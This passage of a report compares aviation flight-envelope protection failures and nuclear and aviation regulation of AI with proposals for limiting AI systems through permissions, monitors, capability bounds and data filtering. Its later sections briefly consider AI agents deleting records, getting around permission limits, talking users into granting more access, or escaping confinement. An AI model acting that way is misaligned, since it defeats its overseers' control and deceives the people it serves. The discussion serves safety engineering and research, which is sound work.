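French courts took much longer to assign responsibility. A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026) and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, a few minutes of either company's revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal to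 France's highest court. The judgment goes further than the investigators did, who listed the pilots' inputs among the causes and had no mandate to apportion blame.

### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched down without any input from the pilots. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft reached 8.4° nose-down and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, more gently. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 people seriously. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

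The flight computers had a filter for false angle-of-attack readings. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, the computers compared three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those moved well away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike of any size, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through because the computers had just stopped using the stored value. The computers then responded to a false reading of a dangerously high angle of attack.

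The air data unit had probably labeled one measurement's value as another, for example sending an altitude as an angle of attack. It marked the false values as valid. Investigators never found the cause. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault and radio interference each unlikely, and could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the flight control system in 1991 and 1992 without noticing the gap. The design still met its target for failure rate, since this was the only such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours and the certification rules allow a failure of this severity about once in ten million hours. But a large fleet will eventually experience failures that rare, and the low rate did not mean that anyone understood the fault in advance. Airbus issued a procedure for crews and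 then redesigned the filter.

### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one

The Qantas filter failed on data from one faulty unit. On 5 November 2014, about eight minutes after a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao with 109 people on board, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place during the climb and gave faulty readings that agreed with each other. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German investigators, describes what followed.

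The frozen vanes gave the computers an angle of attack of about 4.5°, which was harmless at first. But an aircraft stalls at a lower angle as it approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower alpha-prot, the angle at which the protection begins, as the Mach number rises. When the aircraft reached Mach 0.675, alpha-prot had fallen to 4.2°, below the false reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection took over and lowered the nose.

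The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began. The computers had meanwhile rejected the third vane, the only one giving the correct angle, because it disagreed with the other two.

From then on, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. The crew checked that the airspeed was right, but found no procedure in their handbook for what was happening. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who worked out that two vanes might have frozen. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off one of the two misleading air data units. This put the aircraft into alternate law, which stopped the protection, and they could let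 go of the stick.

False readings can also keep a protection from working. In November 2008, during a check flight near Perpignan, France, water froze inside two of an A320's angle-of-attack sensors. The water had entered when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. Unaware of the problem, the crew slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection. The frozen sensors still showed a safe angle, so the protection never activated. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

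Both aircraft had a common-mode failure that voting between sensors could not catch. A cross-check between different kinds of measurement would be more likely to catch it, because a vane that does not move while the speed and pitch change is probably stuck. But engineers have to think of the fault before they can design such a check.

Before Lufthansa 1829, EASA's *Emergency AD 2012-0264-E* (2012) had described an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors had become blocked, and named the new conical plates around them as the suspected cause. Airbus had the conical plates replaced with the older flat ones. The A321 on Lufthansa 1829 also had flat plates, and Airbus counts the incident as the only undue activation with that design in more than 300 million flight hours.

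After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus warned airlines that in such a case even full back stick might not stop the descent. It told crews to leave one air data unit on and switch off the other two, which forces the aircraft into alternate law. EASA made the procedure compulsory on 9 December 2014, five weeks after the flight, and its *AD 2015-0087* (2015) later ordered sensor replacements. EASA's *AD 2019-0309* (2019) does not allow the emergency procedure to stay in an aircraft's flight manual once the aircraft has the modifications. A crew that used the procedure unnecessarily would lose envelope protection.

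### The 737 MAX: too much authority on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a flight computer pushing an aircraft into the ground, but it did not involve envelope protection in the strict sense. The pilot's control column connects to the elevators through cables and hydraulics, not fly-by-wire, and the pilot can stall the aircraft.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, their casings produce lift, which makes the nose easier to raise just when the rules require the pilot to feel more resistance. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft handle as the rules required, rather than to hold it below a maximum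 angle of attack.

Boeing first gave MCAS authority to move the tail by 0.6° at a time, for use at high speed. During flight testing, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5°. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It could also act again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it, so repeated activations could move the tail much further than 2.5°. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the tail from trimming nose-down. Boeing bypassed that cut-out for MCAS because MCAS could not have worked with it. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

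On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time with the trim switches, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta.

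On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while American and French investigators thought a bird had hit the sensor. This crew had heard of MCAS and switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

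Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", the same rating regulators gave to the loss of airspeed on the A330. Both ratings understated the danger because they relied on optimistic estimates of how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but its simulator tests did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

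Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more. It acts once for each rise in angle of attack, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors cannot identify the faulty one, but Boeing did not need to identify it because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Designers have less freedom to switch off stall protection whenever sensors disagree if a fly-by-wire aircraft's safety case relies on that protection.

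### The A320 recall: a fault inside the computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft soon recovered, but the crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least 15 people to hospital.

Airbus traced the event to one of the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November it announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a particular version of their software. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory, so the computer may calculate a wrong command from correct measurements. Some space-weather scientists noted that solar activity had been unremarkable on the day of the event, and suggested a cosmic ray from further away. Fourteen years earlier, after Qantas 72, the Australian investigators had listed this kind of event as a continuing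 risk to aircraft.

EASA's emergency directive, 2025-0268-E, required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators might move enough to overload the structure. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320s in service. Most only needed the previous software version reinstalled, which took a few hours, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still had to be fixed.

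An update had therefore introduced a weakness that the old software did not have. It had reached thousands of aircraft, and regulators grounded them all after one incident. They could do this because every airline knew which software each of its aircraft carried and a tested earlier version was available.

### Evidence that protection helps

Envelope protection leaves little record when it works. On 20 July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that they were losing speed. The high angle-of-attack protection activated, and there were no injuries or damage. The BEA published a report on this event, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection on Approach* (2014), but many similar events probably stay in an airline's own records. Comparing the accidents caused by the protections with those they prevented would therefore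 badly undercount the prevented ones.

US Airways 1549 is the most famous case in favour of envelope protection. On 15 January 2009, an A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. Early in the emergency, he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection.

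Sullenberger's A320 came down slower than he had intended, with a high angle of attack. The protection let him pull the stick fully back near the water without any risk of a stall. But investigators found that the computers had also weakened his last inputs, although the aircraft was still about 3.5° below its maximum angle of attack. It hit the water at about 12.5 feet a second, against the 3.5 feet a second assumed when the A320 was certified for ditching, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The protection may therefore have made the landing harder, but nobody can say whether Sullenberger would have stalled without it.

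Accident rates cover many more flights, but it is harder to infer causes from them. Airbus's figure of 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents also reflects other improvements in the latest generation of airliners, which have flown mostly in years when training and maintenance were improving everywhere. Sorting by generation also groups the 737 MAX with older designs, because it lacks full fly-by-wire. Its two crashes are therefore counted in the group without envelope protection, even though an automatic function caused them.

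A fairer comparison would use aircraft of about the same age doing the same work. The A320 family and the 737 Next Generation, the model before the MAX, roughly meet those conditions, and only the A320 family has envelope protection. Boeing's yearly accident summaries have shown roughly similar rates of fatal accidents for the two. This makes it hard to credit the protections with most of the 89%. It does not prove that they are useless, because most fatal accidents have other causes, such as running off a runway, and one crash can shift either rate noticeably.

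### When the crew has to take over

Under the Airbus procedure introduced after Lufthansa 1829, pilots deliberately switch the aircraft into alternate law, the control law in which the crew of Air France 447 lost control. The Lufthansa crew managed it easily. They were flying in daylight, trusted their airspeed readings, had engineers to consult, and knew why they were switching off the air data unit. They then spent the last hour of the flight getting used to the systems and preparing to land. The Air France aircraft went into alternate law at night, without the crew choosing it, and left its flight envelope less than a minute later.

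A designer can make a limiter switch off at the first sign of bad data or stay on until the evidence is stronger. Switching off early would have prevented the Lufthansa descent, but it would also leave more crews unprotected because of faults that last only seconds. On Air France 447, the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, yet the aircraft stayed in alternate law until it hit the water. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, so crews need a way to switch off a limiter that is acting wrongly and enough practice to fly without one.

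Pilots have little chance to practice flying without envelope protections, because they almost never fail. In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that covered high-altitude flying in alternate law, an approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and a landing with no airspeed display.

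## What nuclear and aviation regulators require of AI in their own fields

Companies want to use machine learning in nuclear plants and aircraft, so regulators in both industries have had to work out what evidence would justify it. Most of their answers are still drafts or discussion papers. So far, regulators are open to AI mainly where its mistakes would do limited harm or where simpler equipment can contain them.

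### Nuclear: conventional limits around an AI component

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator may still reject a use that another accepts.

The paper states that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. A nuclear risk assessment requires this figure because it combines the failure probabilities of individual components. Engineers can estimate it for a relay by counting failures among thousands of identical relays in similar service. A trained model fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs come up, and nobody can list them in advance. The regulators add that most AI systems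 are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance that they are safe.

Their remedy is to have conventional equipment limit what goes into the AI and what comes out. Suppose an AI adjusts a valve to save energy, and a mechanical stop keeps the valve between 40% and 60% open. If analysts can show that the plant is safe however the valve moves within that range, they can rely on the stop, which they know how to assess, without knowing how often the AI chooses badly.

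The phrase "however the valve moves" matters because a series of individually harmless outputs can be dangerous. MCAS, for example, could move the 737 MAX's tail only a limited amount at a time, but it could do so repeatedly.

The three regulators also sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. If a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps design a safety system, the regulators expect a robust check. If there is no time, as when AI helps control or protect the reactor, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage. The regulators accept that some uses may be too dangerous to justify and that a simpler technology is often better.

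Designers can easily misjudge how serious a failure would be. In one of the paper's examples, an AI analyses the turbine's maintenance records and recommends skipping some maintenance. The AI has no connection to the reactor, but a neglected turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor's protection system may have to act. In another example, an AI takes over a hazardous task inside a glovebox. The risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation exposure that workers avoid.

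### Which uses a study for the British regulator found supportable

ONR commissioned a more detailed study from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which gives advice but does not set ONR policy. Adelard concluded that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software except in the simplest applications. A company therefore has to justify the whole system around the component, including the people. How hard that is depends largely on how much the AI is allowed to do by itself.

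| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Prospects for justifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Finds or presents data for staff to interpret | Fairly good for retrieving documents, much harder for summarising them |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | Depends on whether staff can judge the advice, since the AI cannot reliably explain it |
| Limited control | Moves a single valve, or changes a setting up to a preset limit | Analysts may be able to list the possible wrong outputs, but not predict when they will occur |
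| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems | Only where every possible behaviour is safe, as with a robot confined to an enclosed space |

Adelard recommended working out methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. It described three arguments a company could make for a particular use of AI: that the plant can tolerate any AI failure, that other equipment or people will prevent a failure from causing harm, and that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

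Limiting an AI's output does not by itself satisfy the British duty to keep reducing risk. According to the study, a random number generator behind the same limits could not cause an immediate hazard either. The company still has to show that the AI does the job better than the alternatives.

The architecture Adelard proposed resembles a reactor's protection system in that a simpler system monitors a more complicated one. Monitors check that the inputs are of a kind the AI was built for and that its outputs stay inside an operating envelope known to be safe. If they detect a problem, they put the plant into a safe state or hand over to a person, because conventional software usually cannot replace the AI. The person needs enough time and information to take over. Adelard warned against relying on the confidence scores that many models produce, because there is little evidence that they match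 the real probability that the model is right.

A tighter envelope is easier to monitor but further limits what the AI can usefully do. The trade-off is mildest when conventional software can check the AI's proposals before anyone uses them. An AI that designs components could fail most of the time and still be worth having, provided engineers can recognise its good designs.

Adelard generally assumed that a model stops learning before it enters service. If the model kept learning, the company would have to show that every way it might change was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Even planned updates take a lot of work, because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere and the company has to validate all of it again. In conventional software, engineers can usually work out which other parts a fix affects.

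Nuclear plants have used AI cautiously. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that plants were focusing on uses unrelated to safety. In late 2024, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing one of the more advanced uses, a generative AI tool called Neutron Enterprise from the startup Atomic Canyon. It helps staff search a huge collection of technical documents and has no part in controlling the reactor, which puts it at the lowest of Adelard's levels. Staff can check a result by opening the document, but they are less likely to notice if the tool misses a relevant one.

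### Aviation: levels of automation and kinds of learning

EASA also classifies AI by how it shares work with people, using levels that EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Level 0 AI processes information without any link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists people with information or decisions. Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it. Level 3 AI works with little or no human involvement while it operates.

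In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules for AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules prepare for Level 1 and Level 2 AI. They cover supervised learning, in which each training example includes the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in unlabelled data. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general rules to each area of aviation, but did not list it among its recent work in September.

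EASA has made less progress on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. EASA (2026) covered both in a June draft of its guidance and took comments until 12 August. In some of the Level 3 operations it considers, the person responsible would be elsewhere, or there would be nobody at all.

In the United States, the FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles for the agency's future work rather than rules for manufacturers. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA can assess a fixed model as one version of a product and treat an update as a new version. An aircraft whose model keeps learning may behave differently a month after inspectors approve it, so somebody would have to keep checking it throughout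 its life. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience.

### A standard for machine learning on aircraft

Aviation regulators often rely on technical standards written by industry committees. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on one for machine learning since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the draft.

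Aviation standards require more careful development and checking of conventional software as the consequences of failure grow, rather than assigning the software a failure rate. Engineers must also be able to trace the code back to the aircraft's requirements. Nobody can trace the numbers inside a trained model this way, so the draft standard relies more on the training data, the training process and the model's measured performance. A model that sometimes makes mistakes can therefore qualify if it meets agreed performance thresholds.

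The first edition allows only supervised learning that is completed before the model enters service. Aviation standards grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The draft allows models in components no more critical than level C, which normally corresponds to failures rated "major". The committee chose this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

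This protects passengers only if the rating is right. The "major" ratings for lost airspeed readings on the A330 and for MCAS were too low. A similar mistake could allow machine learning into a function that the committee meant to exclude.

A designer can still use a level C model in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if existing rules for the system permit it and an independent conventional component meets the stricter level. The aircraft's safety would then depend mainly on the conventional component, which is close to what the nuclear regulators propose.

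The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee has missed its target of publishing in June 2026. Its new target is 31 December, according to its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, which separate reports will cover.

### The operational design domain

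An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which designers have built and tested an automated system. For software that finds a runway in camera images, the domain might specify the time of day, the visibility, the aircraft's height and the runway types. The domain is the nearest equivalent in this field to an operating envelope.

EASA's 2024 guidance uses the term for the conditions in which the machine-learning component should work, and "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should work. The developer has to relate the two. If an aircraft may fly at night but its camera software works only by day, another part of the system has to handle night flight. The developer also uses the domain to decide what data to collect, because the model has not learned to handle conditions missing from its training examples.

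In 2023, Fateh Kaakai, one of the chairs of the standards committee, and colleagues proposed a way to sort this data. An edge case has one quantity at the limit of its permitted range, such as the lowest permitted visibility. In a corner case, several quantities are at their limits together, such as low visibility, a low sun and the greatest permitted distance from the runway. A model may handle each extreme separately but fail on the combination, so developers have to look for corner cases deliberately.

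Adelard also includes in the domain how often each kind of input occurs. A model usually performs best on what was common in its training data. Suppose a model for spotting cracks was trained mostly on photographs of new pipes. As the plant ages, every photograph might still meet the written conditions, but the share showing old pipes would grow, and the model's error rate could rise with it. An ordinary operating limit doesn't depend on frequency, so a pressure of 2,300 pounds per square inch is within its limit however often it occurs.

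Some of these conditions are also hard to measure. A limit such as "adequate lighting" would fail ONR's tests for a sound operating rule. Software that judges whether a photograph is clear enough may itself need machine learning, which raises the same doubts. Adelard suggested changing the surroundings instead. The company can install lamps and a light meter so operators have a number to check.

PilotEye, an aircraft system from the American company Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, shows how a narrow domain helps. It uses neural networks to find other aircraft in camera images and warns the pilot about them, but it does not steer the pilot's own aircraft. The companies have sought FAA certification for it. Because it depends on cameras, it cannot be expected to find an aircraft hidden in cloud, and a pilot who receives no warning still has to keep looking out of the window.

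### Agreement on supervision, and open questions about language models

Neither industry accepts that a human supervisor's presence is enough to make an AI safe. The three nuclear regulators worry that operators will stop checking a system that is usually right. EASA wants a workable role for the person, with training, alerts and a way to override the AI. Adelard observed that companies sometimes include a person mainly to have somebody to blame. Air France 447 shows that even a crew with full control of the aircraft may not understand a failure in time.

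The regulators also prefer models that stay fixed in service, but have not settled what evidence would allow a model to keep learning. The nuclear regulators have no failure probability for AI and have not adopted another measure of reliability in its place. They do not expect agreed standards for nuclear AI soon.

Large language models are the least settled case. In September, EASA listed them among the emerging technologies to discuss at a conference that month. Adelard notes that developers typically train them with a mixture of unsupervised, supervised and reinforcement learning. A typical language model therefore falls outside the first edition of the aviation standard, no matter how harmless its use is.

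An operational design domain is also hard to write for a model that accepts any text. A designer can restrict who uses the model and for what, but two questions on the same subject can still differ in countless ways. The output is no easier to limit. A mechanical stop can keep a valve below 60%, but no simple device can detect whether a summary of a maintenance procedure has left out a step. Adelard considered it generally impossible to eliminate false but plausible answers from these models, so the surrounding system has to catch them.

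Conventional limits work better on how a language model's text is used than on the text itself. A plant can give the model read-only access to documents and no connection to equipment, which limits its direct effects but not its influence on the people who read its answers. If the plant lets the model act as an agent that operates other software, the model moves towards Adelard's highest level of autonomy, where monitors could often detect an unsafe state only after the agent had caused it.

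A plant that has never installed a language model may also run code written by one. Adelard expects such code to become more common in ready-made industrial products, and buyers may not know it is there. EASA's approach to software tools partly addresses this. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. When a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, EASA wants the tool to meet a standard that matches the risk.

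## Choosing which quantities of an AI system to limit

Reactor designers know that coolant pressure is worth limiting, but nobody has settled what to limit in an AI system. ControlAI's briefs name capabilities, nuclear regulators prefer to limit what an AI's output can affect, and policymakers have often chosen to limit the computing power used in training. Some of these would work much better as limits than others.

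### What makes a quantity worth limiting

Pressure and angle of attack are good quantities to limit because instruments can measure them immediately, known physical laws connect them to the harm, and they change slowly enough for a person or machine to act.

A limited quantity can be measured indirectly. Reactor operators cannot directly read how close the fuel is to losing contact with liquid water, so they estimate this from other readings, using formulas with known errors. The required margin depends on the formula. The NRC licence bases for Watts Bar 1, a reactor in Tennessee, set a minimum safety ratio of 1.23 to 1.25 for the main formulas. Where those do not apply, engineers use an older formula and require a ratio of at least 1.3, or 1.45 at pressures between 500 and 1,000 pounds per square inch.

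Airspeed is easy to measure, but it predicts a stall less reliably than angle of attack does. Many light aircraft have an airspeed indicator but no angle-of-attack indicator, so their pilots watch airspeed instead. A safety working group cited in the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet for private pilots, believes that poor awareness of angle of attack has contributed to fatal accidents.

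Safety engineers call the time available for action the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. Protection works only if:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < process safety time*

Suppose an AI agent can delete a company's records in two seconds, and the engineer who receives the alert needs five minutes to read it. Even an accurate alert may then be useless. The company has to block the deletion before it starts, or keep copies that the agent cannot reach so that the engineer has time to respond before the deletion does lasting harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three established methods of hazard analysis to a coding agent at an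 imagined AI company and likewise found that delays in monitoring and intervention can defeat otherwise sound controls.

### Controls outside the model and inside it

People often speak of AI "guardrails" without saying what they apply to. *AI Guardrails*, by the safety engineer John McDermid and colleagues, tries to be more specific (University of York, *New white paper*, 2024). It separates extrinsic controls, which limit what a model's outputs can do, from intrinsic controls, which developers build into the model itself. If an AI assistant shops with a bank card, a spending limit on the card is an extrinsic control, while training the assistant to be thrifty is an intrinsic one.

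In one of the paper's examples, a limiter can keep a drone flown by an AI model a set margin away from a stall. Sensors measure the margin, the shape of the wing determines where the stall begins, and a flight computer can react in time. The limit would not have to change if the owner installed a completely different model.

The paper's other example is an AI that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its errors show only after they have caused harm. Even then, a patient may have got worse because the advice was bad or because the illness was severe, and no bedside instrument can distinguish the two causes.

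Developers can still limit such a system's advice. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the developers of an experimental sepsis adviser, explains that they let it choose only among decisions that doctors make relatively often. This rules out bizarre treatments, but it still allows a common treatment for a patient it doesn't suit and would exclude a rare treatment that happened to be better. The developers could measure how often doctors had made a decision, but that is only loosely related to whether the decision is right for a particular patient.

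Both examples have a stated use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers judge within a particular domain of use, from the "upstream" safety of a general model. A general model has no stall margin to maintain or patient to protect until somebody applies it to a particular task. Limiting the domain makes the other limits easier to choose, but it may be hard to check that the system stays within that domain. A geofence can keep a drone inside a field, but a check for medical questions may miss one that looks like a question about a character in a novel.

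### Physical outputs and permissions

AI systems that move physical things are the easiest to bound. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes tests in which a language model commanded real drones. The drones flew only inside netted cages, below 3 metres and at no more than 2 metres a second, while a safety pilot held a radio switch that could stop them. The paper concludes that safety claims for an operational version could rest only on a properly assured monitor and stop, not on the model. The researchers' own monitor and stop had not been properly assured.

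Even here, a speed limit alone is not enough. A drone that loses power at 3 metres hits the ground at about 7.7 metres a second, nearly four times the speed limit. The speed limit only restricts powered flight, so the drone also needs a ceiling to limit how hard it can fall and a net to limit whom it can fall on.

For software agents, the closest equivalent is a limit on actions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose managing the danger of losing control of an AI system through the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The context is the task and the setting. An affordance is something the system could use to affect the world, such as an email account, and a permission is what the system may do with it, such as drafting messages but not sending them. They advise first asking whether the task needs the affordance,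 then considering every action it would make possible, and then granting only the permissions the task requires.

According to Apollo Research's summary, Stix and colleagues chose these factors because an approach that starts from capabilities is not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. Permissions are easy to measure and quick to enforce, since software can compare each requested action with a list before carrying it out. They are less closely connected to harm. Permission to read one folder is narrow, but permission to run code can cover nearly anything the computer can do, and nobody can list every action a web browser makes possible. Stix and colleagues also expect that future systems might talk poorly informed users into granting more access.

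### The case for bounding capabilities

Limiting a model's permissions works only as long as the model cannot get around the limits, which is the best reason to limit its capabilities as well. A model with no knowledge of how to break into computers cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative, so nobody has to work out its intentions.

The research group Convergence Analysis has developed this idea furthest, under the name Bounded AI. The group describes a space in which each dimension is one capability, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion. Some combinations of capabilities would let a system cause a catastrophe that people could not interrupt, and others are enough to deliver much of what people hope to gain from superintelligence. The group conjectures that a region exists between the two, where systems are very useful but not capable of such a catastrophe. These systems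 would be "spiked", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. For example, a model for designing drugs needs to know a great deal of chemistry but does not need to understand politics or be good at persuading people.

The boundary of safe operation depends on combinations of skills, much as a reactor core's limits depend on power, temperature and pressure together. Skill at planning might be harmless in a model whose knowledge is limited to chemistry but dangerous in one that can also attack computers. A separate cap on each skill would therefore either miss some dangerous combinations or forbid many safe ones.

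The proposal also distinguishes a model from the whole system around it, because the whole system's effects are what matter. Software that lets a model act as an agent can add capabilities, while a monitor on its reasoning can remove some. A model that lacks knowledge of viruses may gain some when somebody connects it to a search engine. Anyone who sets a limit by testing the model alone has to repeat the work after adding a tool, just as a nuclear plant's safety analysis has to cover a new pump.

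If developers are unsure that a system is weak enough, the proposal also requires that people be able to interrupt it in time. This works only if the effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, which is the same concern as with process safety time. The group also discusses a deliberately odd idea, a scientist AI that knows only Sumerian and works with a second system that passes on only the text relevant to its field. If the scientist AI escaped, it could do little and would be easy to spot.

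Convergence Analysis accepts that Bounded AI does not suit some work. In fields such as medical research and psychotherapy, the skills that help people are hard to separate from those that could hurt them. The group also excludes using Bounded AI to automate alignment research as a whole, because people do not understand that field well enough to say which effects would be safe.

### Whether capabilities come apart

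The conjecture fails if a developer cannot raise one capability without raising the rest. Test scores give some reason to worry about this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, so they are not really independent. In people, a single dimension usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

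Models also show signs of specialisation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, though the later figure comes from only four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, which predicts most benchmark results well. It also describes a separate analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

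These correlations come from models whose developers were trying to make them good at everything. Some of the correlation arises because newer models beat older ones at most tasks. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. A general factor also doesn't rule out particular gaps. As Convergence Analysis notes, people with dyscalculia have trouble with numbers while their general intelligence is unaffected. The group's examples of gaps in AI, from early 2025, are weaker evidence. OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, a gap that nobody designed and that the next model might not have.

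Deliberately creating a gap is a better test. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents about biological threats from a language model's training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of terms, then checked those documents with a classifier trained on experts' labels. They wanted a model with much less of this knowledge but about as much general knowledge as an unfiltered one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Filtering weakened the unwanted capability more in larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

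*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing power it takes to restore a missing capability by further training, using protein models of several sizes trained on filtered data. The field has lacked such a measure. A regulator could in principle set a minimum for this amount of computing power. It would show how hard the capability is to restore, but not how much harm would follow if someone restored it.

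### Byrnes's objection: nobody can write the specification

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out acceptable behaviour and tolerable errors for each use of AI.

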